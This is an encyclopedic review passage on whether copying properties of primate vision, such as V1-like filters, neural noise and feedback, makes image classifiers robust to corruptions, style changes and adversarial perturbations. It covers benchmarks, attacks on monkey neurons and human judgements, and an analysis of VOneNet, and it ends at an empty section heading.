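# Brain-like representations and processing as a route to AI that is robust to unfamiliar inputs

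## Unfamiliar inputs and why researchers look to the brain

In machine learning, robustness is the ability of a trained model to keep performing well when its inputs differ from the data it learned from. Artificial neural networks have often lacked this ability. For example, a network that labels ordinary photographs accurately may mislabel the same objects in fog, in a drawing, or after a change too faint for a person to notice. Human and animal vision usually copes with such changes, so researchers in neuroscience and machine learning have tried to make networks more robust by copying properties of the brain, such as the filtering done by early visual neurons, the variability of neural responses, and feedback from higher to lower brain areas. Most of the evidence on this approach concerns image recognition.

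### Three ways an image can be unfamiliar

ResNet-50, a convolutional network from 2015, is a convenient example because many groups have tested it, although larger networks trained on more data have since outperformed it. A convolutional network is a stack of layers in which small filters slide across the image and each layer passes its output to the next. After training on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories, ResNet-50 labels about 76% of new ImageNet photographs correctly. This is its clean accuracy, meaning accuracy on unmodified test inputs from the training distribution. ResNet-50 fails on several kinds of out-of-distribution inputs, which are inputs that differ systematically from the data a model was trained on.

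Common corruptions are untargeted degradations of an image, such as noise, blur, fog and compression. ResNet-50 loses slightly more accuracy to them than AlexNet does, although AlexNet is three years older and has nearly twice the error rate on clean photographs.

A change of style or viewpoint can alter how an object looks even when the picture stays sharp. In *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020), Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues introduced ImageNet-R, a test set of 30,000 paintings, toys, embroideries and other renditions of 200 ImageNet categories. ResNet-50 mislabelled 7.9% of ordinary photographs from those categories and 63.9% of the renditions. The eight networks tested in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) typically scored between 70 and 80% on standard ImageNet images but far lower when the viewpoint was slightly unusual. Networks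 do worst on objects turned 90° from their usual pose, according to *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (2024).

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, computed to make a model make a mistake. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the network ResNet-50 confidently labels an imperceptibly altered photograph of a chihuahua as a microwave.

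Whether an input is out-of-distribution depends on the training set as much as on the image. Hendrycks and colleagues tested a larger network pretrained on about a billion Instagram pictures, and error on ImageNet-R fell from 57.5% to 24.2%. But Instagram is full of drawings and cartoons, which ImageNet's creators had deliberately left out, so the renditions in ImageNet-R may no longer have been unfamiliar to the network.

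### Measuring corruption: ImageNet-C

The standard test for common corruptions is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, made by applying 15 corruptions at five severities to ImageNet's validation photographs. They discourage training on the test corruptions, since the aim is to measure how a model handles degradations it has not met. Fog hides an object more than a change of brightness does, so they divide a model's errors on each corruption by AlexNet's errors on the same one:

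$$CE_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

Here *E* is the error rate at severity *s* of corruption *c*. The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average over the 15 corruptions, in per cent. AlexNet scores 100 by construction, and lower is better. ResNet-50 scores 76.7, but most of the improvement comes from its higher clean accuracy. When Hendrycks and Dietterich first subtracted each model's clean error, to count only the accuracy lost to corruption, ResNet-50 scored 105.

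### Attacks and adversarial training

ImageNet-C measures average performance over changes that nobody aimed at the model. An adversarial test asks about the worst change within some limit. The usual way to look for it is projected gradient descent, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, established as the standard attack. It needs access to the network's weights and works as follows:

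1. Start from the original image plus a small random change.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's answer is. The gradient gives, for every pixel value, the direction of change that increases the loss.
3. Move every pixel value a small fixed step in that direction.
4. If the total change now exceeds the limit, move the image back to the nearest permitted one. Return to step 2.

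In symbols, one round is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big)$$

where *x* is the original image, *y* its correct label, *θ* the network's weights, *L* the loss and *α* the step length. *S* is the set of permitted changes, and Π is the move back into it.

Accuracy under attack means little without the perturbation size, which is the largest change the attack may make, and the norm used to measure it. Under the L-infinity norm, no pixel value may change by more than the limit. Under the L2 norm, the limit applies to the square root of the summed squared changes, so an attack can change a few pixels a lot if it barely changes the rest. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of robust models, uses an L-infinity size of 4/255 for ImageNet, which is four brightness levels out of 255. For CIFAR-10, a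 set of small pictures in ten categories, it uses 8/255 under L-infinity or 0.5 under L2.

Adversarial training turns the attack into a lesson. For each batch of training images, the procedure runs projected gradient descent against the current network, then adjusts the weights so that the network labels the perturbed images correctly. Mądry and colleagues write this as a minimisation wrapped around a maximisation:

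$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

Their CIFAR-10 network reached 95.2% clean accuracy with normal training and 87.3% with adversarial training. The adversarially trained network kept 45.8% accuracy under a 20-step attack of size 8/255. Later models also lost clean accuracy. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 30 adversarially trained ImageNet models with normally trained networks of the same architecture and found that adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by an average of 8.5 percentage points.

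### When an attack fails for the wrong reason

A failed attack does not prove that a model is robust, because a better attack may exist. Computing the worst case is intractable for networks of useful size, so accuracy under any given attack is only an upper bound on worst-case accuracy. The bound can be very loose when there is gradient masking, in which a defence appears robust because it hides the gradients an attack needs. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe three ways this happens. A defence may include an operation with no usable gradient, add randomness that makes each gradient estimate unreliable, or repeat a computation so many times that the gradient vanishes or explodes. They examined nine defences from a leading 2018 conference and found that seven relied on these effects. Their new attacks broke six of the seven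 completely and the other partially.

Athalye and colleagues used adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs with knowledge of the particular defence. If the defence is random, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws. If it includes an operation with no gradient, the attacker substitutes a smooth approximation when working backwards through the network. They also listed warning signs of masking: a one-step attack outperforms a many-step attack, random search succeeds where gradients fail, or an attack of unlimited size still leaves some images correctly labelled. These signs are useful, but Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that a defence that injects noise can show none of them and still mask its gradients. Adaptive attacks by a defence's own inventors are not sufficient evidence either.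 Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke thirteen published defences whose inventors had tried such attacks.

This history matters for brain-inspired models because some of them need to be tested with attacks designed for each one. RobustBench tests its entries with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. At its launch, RobustBench excluded networks that behave randomly or run an optimisation loop before answering, because standard attacks often fail on these networks and the failure is little evidence that they are robust. Neural variability and some forms of predictive feedback, two properties that researchers have copied from the brain, produce networks of these kinds.

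### Gains that do not carry over

Protecting a model against one kind of unfamiliar input often fails to protect it against another, and can make it worse at handling the other kind. Hendrycks and colleagues found that an adversarially trained ResNet-50 mislabelled 68.6% of the ImageNet-R renditions, compared with 63.9% for the normally trained one. It also mislabelled 25.1% of the ordinary photographs, compared with 7.9%, so the gap between photographs and renditions shrank only because the network had become so much worse at photographs. In *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023) also found, across 55 ImageNet models, that adversarial training lowered a given architecture's accuracy on most of the test sets with natural or synthetic shifts.

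Adversarial training has mixed effects even among common corruptions, helping with noise and many blurs but harming performance on fog and altered contrast. In one comparison, accuracy on the most severe contrast corruption fell from 85.66% to 55.29%. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) offers an explanation based on spatial frequency, the fineness of detail in an image. Noise adds mostly fine detail, which adversarial training teaches a network to ignore, whereas fog and contrast changes affect the coarse variations of light and dark that the network then relies on more. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) reports the same losses alongside a better average over all corruptions, so an average score can hide them.

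Other methods are just as uneven. Training on heavily distorted images improved results on both ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R, but Hendrycks and colleagues found that it hardly helped when a network trained to classify North American shopfronts was tested on French ones, where its error roughly doubled. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026), however, identifies conditions in which adversarial perturbations improve accuracy after a natural shift.

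Classifiers that are robust to attack also do not necessarily categorize images as people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) generated images on which two adversarially trained classifiers confidently disagreed, then asked 60 people which of the two labels fitted. On the images generated using a given classifier, that classifier matched individual participants' choices 48.6 to 51.3% of the time, which is chance level. The majority choice of the other participants matched them about 86% of the time. These images are a severe test because they were generated specifically to make classifiers disagree. However, 17 other robust models that were not used to generate the images also agreed with participants less often (67.3% of choices) than participants agreed with one another (81.3%).

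### Answering correctly and recognising doubt

A model can behave safely on an unfamiliar input either by answering correctly or by recognising that its answer cannot be trusted. Mineault and colleagues include both in their definition of robustness, which covers performing well, failing gracefully and "knowing what you do not know". ResNet-50 has no built-in way to recognise when its answer cannot be trusted. Its probabilities for 1,000 categories always add up to one, so it produces a label for any image, and the chihuahua shows that a label can be wrong even when its probability is high.

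The two abilities need different tests. To measure how often a model answers correctly, researchers count errors. To measure how well it recognizes doubt, they check whether a warning score is reliably higher on inputs that the model gets wrong, or on inputs from outside its training distribution. A driving system that cannot identify an object in a snowstorm may still act safely if it detects the failure and slows the car. A more accurate system with no such signal could be more dangerous on the images it gets wrong. Warning scores also need adaptive testing, because one of the seven methods that Athalye and colleagues broke was a detector of adversarial examples.

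### From the retina to IT

Most of these projects imitate the primate visual system. Cells in the retina turn light into electrical signals, which travel through a relay in the thalamus to the primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical stage of vision. From there, the signals pass through further areas, including V4, to the inferior temporal cortex (IT). This pathway from V1 to IT is called the ventral stream, and it supports object recognition. Connections also run from later areas back to earlier ones.

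Each visual neuron has a receptive field, the region of the visual scene where a stimulus changes the neuron's response. In the retina these regions are small, and many of the cells respond to a spot that is brighter or darker than its surroundings. In V1, simple cells respond to an edge of a particular orientation at a particular place, and complex cells respond to the edge even if it shifts a little. Receptive fields grow along the ventral stream. Many neurons in IT respond to complicated shapes over a large part of the scene, even when the shapes change position or size. Convolutional networks are modeled on this general plan of local filters followed by progressively broader ones.

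One neuron's activity is rarely enough to identify an object, so researchers often study the population response, the joint activity of many neurons. If they record 100 neurons, each image yields 100 firing rates, which they can treat as one point in a space of 100 dimensions. Different views of a dog produce a cloud of points, and recognition requires separating that cloud from the clouds for other objects. Showing the same image twice gives two slightly different points, because neurons' responses vary between presentations. The units in a layer of an artificial network also have a population response, so researchers can compare the network directly with the brain.

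### The argument for copying the brain

Mineault and colleagues wrote *NeuroAI for AI Safety* as a roadmap of ways in which neuroscience might make AI safer. Their case for studying the senses rests on four premises:

1. Brains are robust to inputs on which artificial networks fail.
2. The cause lies in identifiable representations or ways of processing in the brain.
3. Engineers can transfer that cause to an artificial network.
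4. The transfer adds something that ordinary training lacks.

Experiments support the claim that brains are robust, but comparisons based on adversarial examples favor humans. An attacker uses a network's gradients to compute input changes too small for people to notice, and nobody can compute a human brain's gradients to attack it in the same way.

Mineault and colleagues point to evolution as the cause of this robustness, describing it as a vast search that favoured perception able to generalise in the real world. They also distinguish robust features, which stay informative when conditions change, from non-robust features, which predict the label equally well in the training data but then stop working. Networks learn whatever predicts the label, and non-robust features are probably far more numerous. This account makes it plausible that brains represent images differently, but it does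 not identify which property of the brain makes perception robust. The cause might instead be years of varied experience, or something so widely distributed that no one can isolate a part of it. Mineault and colleagues cite a well-known estimate that about 85% of what V1 does remains unexplained, and The Transmitter's *Does the solution to building safe artificial intelligence lie in the brain?*, a shorter statement of the same case, concedes that human resistance to adversarial examples is poorly understood.

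Engineers can try to transfer the brain's robustness without that understanding. They can build in a property that neuroscientists have already described, such as V1's edge filters, or train a network to reproduce recorded brain activity and hope that it also acquires whatever makes the brain robust. Several studies of both kinds report gains, though Mineault and colleagues say that no theory explains the gains from recorded activity. They suggest that the networks may come to rely on coarser features of the image. If so, blurring the images might work as well, and the improvement, though real, would not show that anything specific to the brain had been transferred.

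Testing whether the transfer adds anything requires a suitable baseline. Mineault and colleagues note that most studies using neural data compare their networks with undefended ones. They consider adversarially trained networks a more relevant baseline, because adversarial training with massive data augmentation was still the most successful defence when they wrote. A study that shows only that a brain-inspired network outperforms an undefended ResNet-50 does not test the last premise.

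## How robust primate vision is

Researchers have tested the robustness of biological vision by counting people's mistakes on degraded images and by showing people and monkeys images with small, computed changes, known as adversarial attacks. People recognise objects through many kinds of degradation, although models now often score higher on the easier ones. More surprisingly, the attacks showed that single recording sites in a monkey's visual cortex are at least as easy to disturb as units in an adversarially trained network.

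### People and models on degraded images

*Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) compares models with people on a public dataset in which viewers sort degraded images into 16 categories. Each of the dataset's 65 conditions combines one kind of degradation, such as blur, noise or reduced contrast, with one severity, and four people took part in each. People's accuracy fell significantly in 58 conditions but stayed significantly above chance in 54.

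A blur setting and a contrast setting have no common scale, so Xu and colleagues ranked the conditions by how much they hurt human accuracy:

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar{l}_{d}-\bar{l}_{u}}{s_{u}}$$

Here $\bar{l}_{d}$ and $\bar{l}_{u}$ are people's mean accuracies on degraded and undegraded images, after a logit transform that stretches the scale near 0 and 100%. The divisor $s_{u}$ is the standard deviation of the transformed accuracies on undegraded images. The scores fell into four groups: reference, near, far and extreme. People were guessing in the extreme group, so Xu and colleagues left it out of their comparison with models.

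In the reference group, models usually scored higher than people. In the far group, people often outperformed models on blurred images. The main human advantage on these images is consistency, as human accuracy varied less across kinds of degradation, whereas a model might do very well on one kind and very badly on another.

Two viewers with the same accuracy may still fail on different images. Error consistency measures whether they fail on the same ones, after allowing for the agreement expected by chance:

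$$\kappa = \frac{c_{obs}-c_{exp}}{1-c_{exp}}, \qquad c_{exp} = p_1p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

The observed agreement $c_{obs}$ is the share of images that both viewers get right or both get wrong, and $p_1$ and $p_2$ are their accuracies. For example, two viewers who are each right 80% of the time would agree on 68% of images by chance. If they agree on 84%, their error consistency is 0.5. A value of 1 means they fail on exactly the same images. *LAION-C* (2025), a benchmark of newer distortions for models trained on web-scale data, reports values between 0.15 and 0.45 for models compared with people.

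Xu and colleagues found that people agreed with one another more than almost any model agreed with people. Models trained on images paired with text came closest to human-level agreement most consistently. On mild degradations, convolutional networks agreed with people more than did vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and relate every patch to every other. On severe degradations the order reversed, and the error consistency of convolutional networks came close to zero under blur and noise. However, when a model and a person both mislabelled a mildly degraded image, several models chose the person's wrong label almost as often as another person would.

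Differences between individual models are less certain. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) recalculated published values with confidence intervals and found that the intervals for different models overlapped. Agreement among people was still higher after accounting for this uncertainty.

### Attacking neurons in IT

Without access to a brain's gradients, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, attacked a network that imitated 21 recording sites in a monkey's IT. Each site is the tissue around one electrode, and its response combines the spikes of several neurons. The procedure ran for six days:

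1. Take an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and connect one of its late layers to 21 outputs, one for each site.
2. For each site, use projected gradient descent on the network to find the image change that most raises or lowers the predicted response.
3. Show the monkey the original and changed images in shuffled order, for 100 milliseconds each, and count the spikes that follow.
4. Retrain the network on the new recordings. Return to step 2 the next day with new photographs.

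Guo and colleagues summarised each site's response to these attacks as a normalised sensitivity:

$$\tilde{s}_i(\epsilon) = \frac{1}{\sigma_i}\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \epsilon} |r_i(x) - r_i(x+\delta)|\Big]$$

Here $r_i(x)$ is the response of site *i* to image *x*, δ is the perturbation, ε is its maximum L2 size, and $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of the site's responses to many unmodified images. Dividing by $\sigma_i$ puts neural responses, measured in spikes per second, on the same scale as network responses, which have arbitrary units.

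On average, an attack changed the responses of units near the output of a standard ResNet-50 by more than ten times their normal variation. The IT sites were about ten times less sensitive than these units, which fits the usual belief about primate vision. But units in two adversarially trained networks were slightly less sensitive than the IT sites.

The measured sensitivity of the IT sites is only a lower bound, because Guo and colleagues attacked the monkey through an imperfect imitation, whereas they attacked the network units with exact gradients and kept the best of 100 attempts. As the imitation improved between the second and sixth days, the effect of the smallest perturbations grew 2.7-fold. A better attack on the monkey could therefore only widen the networks' advantage. The comparison is still narrow, because it covers 21 sites in one monkey and the networks had trained against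 L2 perturbations, the same kind that the test used.

The attacks also overturned the preferences of IT sites, which typically respond strongly to some categories and weakly to others. Guo and colleagues took images from each site's least preferred category and computed changes to raise the site's response. For one example site, a perturbation of size 2.5 raised the response to dog pictures to the level of its preferred category. The average size needed was slightly over 2.5 according to the paper's text, but 4.0 across 17 sites according to the caption to its results. At size 10, the sites fired at 310 spikes per second on average, compared with 216 for their preferred categories. The altered images usually did not look like members of the preferred categories.

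A perturbation of size 2.5 is tiny. Spread evenly over the 150,528 colour values of a standard 224-by-224 image, it changes each value by less than two brightness levels out of 255. It can have a large effect because a site's response depends on many values at once. For a small perturbation, the response changes by approximately

$$\Delta r \approx \nabla_x r \cdot \delta$$

An attack shifts each value in the direction that raises the response, so thousands of tiny effects add up. In a random perturbation of the same size, most of these effects cancel. If neurons responded linearly, the total effect would typically be about 400 times smaller than the attack's. Real neurons are not linear, so the figure is only a guide, but Guo and colleagues found that random noise changed the sites' responses far less than their attacks did. This helps explain why earlier experiments had missed the sensitivity.

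People could hardly see the smallest changes. Guo and colleagues showed 50 people pairs of images in quick succession and asked whether the two were identical. For changes of size 1, accuracy was 51%, compared with 50% for guessing. The same people were 97.4% accurate on pairs of obviously different images, so they were paying attention.

### Attacks on human and monkey judgements

A change in one site's response doesn't necessarily change what an animal perceives, so other experiments have measured judgements, starting with Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*. They computed perturbations that fooled ten convolutional networks at once, each with an added layer that imitated the eye's loss of sharpness away from the centre of gaze. The perturbations changed each pixel value by at most 32 on a 0–255 scale (the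 L-infinity size), which is visible but leaves the object recognisable to someone with time to look. Thirty-eight people saw each image for about 70 milliseconds, followed by flickering patterns that limited further processing, and chose between two categories such as cat and dog.

People made more mistakes on the perturbed images than on the originals. They also made more mistakes than on images with the same perturbation turned upside down, so poorer image quality alone does not explain the errors. In another condition, neither available answer was correct. For example, a person choosing between cat and dog might see an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog". People picked the targeted category more often than chance, which suggests that the perturbation contained features they associate with that category.

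Elsayed and colleagues reported that the images generally did not fool people who had unlimited time, but they checked this only informally. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues later ran the cat and dog task without a time limit (*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, 2023). The error rate was 13.5% on perturbed images and 8.9% on controls. They caution that large perturbations may simply cover up useful parts of the image.

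Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling the primate brain with minimal, targeted image manipulation*, altered human faces to resemble monkey faces, monkey faces to resemble human faces, and noise patterns to resemble human faces. They made some of the alterations using a network fitted to face-selective neurons in a monkey's IT, and others by blending in a picture of the target category. People had at least a second to look at each image. With the largest alterations tested, the best methods led people to label 64% of the human faces as monkeys, 77% of the monkey faces as human and 94% of the noise patterns as faces. Perturbations computed against ordinary convolutional networks barely affected people or monkey neurons.

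Yuan and colleagues trained classifiers to identify an image's category from the population response of face-selective neurons in two monkeys, which did not report what they saw. The best method led these classifiers to label 21% of the altered human faces as monkeys, and another method led them to label 91% of the altered noise patterns as faces. The monkey-to-human result could not be interpreted because ordinary image degradation also caused the classifiers to make errors.

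Yuan and colleagues estimate that it takes over 100 times as much image change to alter a person's judgement as to alter a convolutional network's. But they measured image change by mean squared error, which grows with the square of the L2 size. Measured by L2 size, the ratio was about 19 for turning human faces into monkeys and 11 for the reverse. Even these ratios probably overstate human robustness, because it is much easier to optimise an attack on a network.

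The strongest effects came from attacks on adversarially trained networks. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, showed people images for 200 milliseconds and asked them to choose among nine animal categories. With perturbations of L2 size 30 computed on an adversarially trained ResNet-50, about 90% of answers did not match the original category. When the perturbations targeted a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Perturbations of the same size computed on a standard ResNet-50 had almost no effect.

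A perturbation of size 30 is well below the typical distance of 130 between two ImageNet photographs, but it is ten times the size used to train the network. Changes this large can introduce recognisable features of another animal, so some people may have been accurately reporting what the altered picture showed. But blending in a photograph of the target category at the same size did not work, so the changes computed using the network were unusually efficient. Gaziv and colleagues also compared people with a second network of the same design, trained separately, whose weights the attack had not used. Perturbations typically had to be about twice as large to disrupt people as much as they disrupted this network.

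Much smaller perturbations also influence people, though only slightly. Veerabadran and colleagues showed people two altered versions of the same picture side by side, with no time limit, and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. The perturbations had L-infinity sizes from 2/255 to 16/255. In one experiment at the smallest size, people gave the answer the attack was designed to produce in 52% of trials, while a network that had not been used to create the attack gave it in 85.3%. The effect on people was reliable across hundreds of participants, but people still labelled single images with few errors, even at the largest size.

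*Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019) reports reliable agreement between networks' labels for strange images and people's guesses at those labels. The images ranged from television static to altered photographs. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020) found that the agreement fell to near chance after controlling for the choice of images and of available answers. Neither result provides much evidence about human robustness, because guessing a network's label is different from being fooled by the image.

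### Sensitive sites and stable perception

The experiments used different measures of size, but all can be converted approximately to L2 for a colour image with values between 0 and 1.

| Experiment | Approximate L2 size | Viewing time | Effect |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | 2.5 to 4 | 100 ms | An IT site responds to a non-preferred image as strongly as to a preferred one |
| Veerabadran and colleagues | At most 3.5 | Unlimited | People choose the targeted version in 52% of trials |
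| Gaziv and colleagues (2023) | 30 | 200 ms | About 90% of answers leave the original category |
| Yuan and colleagues | 42 | At least 1 s | People label half of the human faces as monkeys |
| Elsayed and colleagues | 49 | About 70 ms, then masks | People make more errors than on control images |

A perturbation that transforms the response of a single site is thus about a tenth of the size that reliably changes a person's answer. Part of this gap may exist because the attacks on perception were weak. Guo and colleagues suggest that primate recognition may be less robust than it seems, and the later results at size 30 partly support this. However, no attack in these experiments has come close to overturning human judgements at size 3.

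Pooling across neurons could explain much of the gap. Suppose a later brain area decides between two categories using a weighted sum of IT responses, $d = \sum_i w_i r_i$. An attack on neuron *j* changes the sum by $w_j\Delta r_j$, plus the weighted changes it causes in other neurons' responses. If the sum includes thousands of neurons and the others hardly change, the decision stays the same.

In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) extended the attacks on IT to small populations in three monkeys. In one experiment with seven sites, they raised a chosen site's response by 3.5 to 5.4 standard deviations on average, while the other six typically stayed close to their normal responses. They could also push populations of about ten sites in a chosen direction with nearly invisible changes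 to the images. They suggest that many different states of IT may correspond to the same percept. This would make the way later areas use IT activity as important as the activity itself. But they did not test what the monkeys or any people saw, so the explanation remains untested.

Pooling protects a decision from attacks on single neurons, but an attacker who knew the weights $w_i$ could push many neurons slightly in the direction that changes the sum. The 2023 attacks on human judgement were closer to this, since they targeted a network's final category choice, and they succeeded at larger sizes. A decisive experiment would estimate an animal's readout, attack it directly and record the animal's choices at the same time. If pooling or readout provides the stability, a network that copied only the responses of individual IT neurons might not have that stability.

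Elsayed and colleagues proposed that connections within and between visual areas, which need time to act, might protect people who can keep looking. They also suggested that people might instead remain vulnerable, but to different perturbations from those that fool feedforward networks. Gaziv and colleagues' 2023 experiments favour the second explanation, because the disruption hardly changed when they varied viewing time from 100 to 800 milliseconds. Extra time may still help against weaker attacks.

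Eye movements could make vision more robust because a perturbation computed for one view of a scene falls on a different part of the retina after the eye moves. In the 2025 study, the model of IT predicted that no single perturbation would push the population's response in a chosen direction across all images. The researchers then imitated natural viewing by showing monkeys sequences of eight crops from a scene, each for about 180 milliseconds. The attack shifted responses by an average of 2.9 standard deviations, close to the 3.2 it achieved with unrelated images. Averaging responses over successive crops made the attack more precise, because its unintended effects partly cancelled while the intended one remained. But each crop had its own perturbation, computed in advance, and the monkeys kept their eyes still. The experiment shows that changing views do not stop an attacker who can adjust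 to each one, but it does not test whether free eye movements protect against a single altered picture.

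## Fixed front ends modelled on the retina and primary visual cortex

Simple formulas approximate the responses of many neurons in the retina and V1. Several groups have built these formulas into a front end, the first processing block of a network, and kept its filters fixed while they trained the layers behind it. *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness* (Dapello, Marques and colleagues, 2020) introduced the best-known example, VOneNet. Very small adversarial perturbations fool a VOneNet much less often than they fool an ordinary network, but it handles common corruptions only slightly better. Later experiments have given conflicting results about whether these benefits require a close match to V1.

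### How VOneNet works

The idea came from a correlation: networks whose activity better predicted recordings from V1 also tended to resist small attacks. Dapello and colleagues therefore removed the first block of an ordinary convolutional network and put a model of V1, the VOneBlock, in its place. An image passes through it as follows:

1. A bank of fixed Gabor filters, each up to 25 pixels wide, measures how well the image matches a striped pattern at each position on a 56-by-56 grid.
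2. A nonlinear step converts the filter outputs into the responses of 256 simple-cell channels and 256 complex-cell channels.
3. A noise generator adds a random amount to every response.
4. A transition layer, a 1 × 1 convolution, mixes the 512 channels at each position down to the 64 that the next layer takes as input. The rest of the original network, the back end, then classifies the image.

Training adjusts only the transition layer and the back end. A Gabor filter is a set of light and dark stripes that fades out away from its centre:

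$$G(x,y)=\frac{1}{2\pi\sigma_x\sigma_y}\exp\!\left[-\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{x'^2}{\sigma_x^2}+\frac{y'^2}{\sigma_y^2}\right)\right]\cos(2\pi f x'+\varphi)$$

$$x'=x\cos\theta+y\sin\theta,\qquad y'=-x\sin\theta+y\cos\theta$$

The angle *θ* sets the orientation of the stripes, *f* their spatial frequency, *φ* their position within the filter, and the two *σ* values the filter's size. Dapello and colleagues drew the orientation, frequency and size of each filter at random from distributions that physiologists had measured in macaque V1, whereas an ordinary network learns its first filters from the training images. These filters vary more than tenfold in size and frequency, while all the first filters in ResNet-50 are 7 pixels wide.

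If $L_\varphi$ is the output of one filter, the simple-cell and complex-cell responses are

$$S=\max(0,L_\varphi),\qquad C=\frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\sqrt{L_\varphi^2+L_{\varphi+\pi/2}^2}$$

where $L_{\varphi+\pi/2}$ comes from the same filter with its stripes shifted by a quarter of a cycle. Suppose that a striped pattern gives outputs of 0.8 and 0.6 from the two filters. The simple cell's response is 0.8 and the complex cell's is $\sqrt{0.64+0.36}/\sqrt{2}\approx0.71$. If the pattern then moves by half a cycle, so that light stripes replace dark ones, the outputs become −0.8 and −0.6. The simple cell's response drops to zero, but the complex cell's is still 0.71.

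The noise imitates the variability of V1 neurons, whose spike counts have a variance roughly equal to their mean. Dapello and colleagues scaled the responses to an average of 0.324 spikes, the mean count for V1 neurons in 25 milliseconds, and gave each unit noise with a variance equal to its response. At the average response, the noise has a standard deviation of √0.324, or about 0.57 spikes, which is larger than the response itself. The back end can still recognise objects because it combines about 1.6 million of these responses.

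### Large gains against very small attacks

Dapello and colleagues compared a VOneNet with a ResNet-50 back end to three other versions of ResNet-50. The first had standard training, and the second had adversarial training with perturbations of L-infinity size 4/255. The third trained on images with noise optimised to confuse it and on photographs repainted in other styles. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

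| Version of ResNet-50 | Clean images | Six small attacks | Common corruptions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Standard training | 75.6 | 16.4 | 38.8 |
| VOneNet | 71.7 | 51.1 | 40.0 |
| Adversarial training | 62.4 | 52.3 | 32.3 |
| Noise-and-style training | 74.1 | 17.3 | 52.6 |

VOneNet had the best average over attacks and corruptions, although it was not the best on either. Adversarial training was slightly more robust to these attacks, but it requires computing perturbations during training and lost much more accuracy on clean images. On corruptions, VOneNet gained only 1.2 percentage points over the standard network, compared with 13.8 for noise-and-style training. The VOneBlock also improved robustness to attack when Dapello and colleagues attached it to AlexNet and to CORnet-S, a network with recurrent connections modelled on the ventral stream.

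The attacks had L-infinity sizes of only 1/1020 and 1/255. The smaller is a quarter of one brightness level, too little for an ordinary screen to display. At 1/255, VOneNet kept about 30% accuracy. A stronger attack, with more gradient samples and a better step size, reduced this to 26%, still far above the standard network's 0.8%. But RobustBench tests ImageNet models at 4/255, and VOneNet's accuracy fell to zero as the attacks grew.

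The fall in accuracy to zero is partly reassuring, because accuracy that stays above zero under unlimited attacks is a sign of gradient masking. Dapello and colleagues also passed gradients through the VOneBlock to the pixels and averaged ten noisy gradient estimates at each step. These checks make it likely that the gains against small perturbations are real.

The modest average change on corruptions combines large gains and large losses. Accuracy rose from 47.0% to 63.3% on pixelated images and from 26.1% to 35.7% on images blurred as if by frosted glass. It fell from 43.6% to 30.1% in fog and from 38.8% to 28.5% when contrast changed.

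### Which components matter

Dapello and colleagues then trained versions of VOneNet that each lacked one property of the VOneBlock. The table shows the change in accuracy relative to the full VOneNet, in percentage points.

| Change to the VOneBlock | Clean images | Small attacks | Common corruptions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Draw filter parameters uniformly, ignoring their distributions in V1 | −0.5 | +0.4 | −1.1 |
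| Remove high-frequency filters | −4.7 | −3.8 | +1.9 |
| Remove low-frequency filters | +0.1 | −1.6 | −0.7 |
| Remove complex cells | +0.8 | −4.5 | +0.6 |
| Remove simple cells | −2.1 | −2.0 | −4.8 |
| Remove noise | +2.6 | −30.6 | +1.5 |

VOneNet's noise helps most against attacks. Without it, the model's accuracy under attack is 20.5%, about four points above the standard ResNet-50's. But adding the same noise to the first block of an ordinary ResNet-50 produced less than half of VOneNet's total improvement over attacks and corruptions, so the filters and the noise work better together than separately. Most of the benefit under attack remained when Dapello and colleagues trained with noise and then switched it off, which suggests that noise during training changes what the back end learns.

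The ranking is different for common corruptions, where simple cells help most and noise and high-frequency filters are slightly harmful. Drawing the filters uniformly, rather than to match the statistics of V1, made little difference, which is some evidence against the view that this match makes VOneNet robust. Dapello and colleagues also point out that VOneNets with and without noise predict V1 recordings about equally well, although their robustness is very different.

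### Wavelets in place of V1

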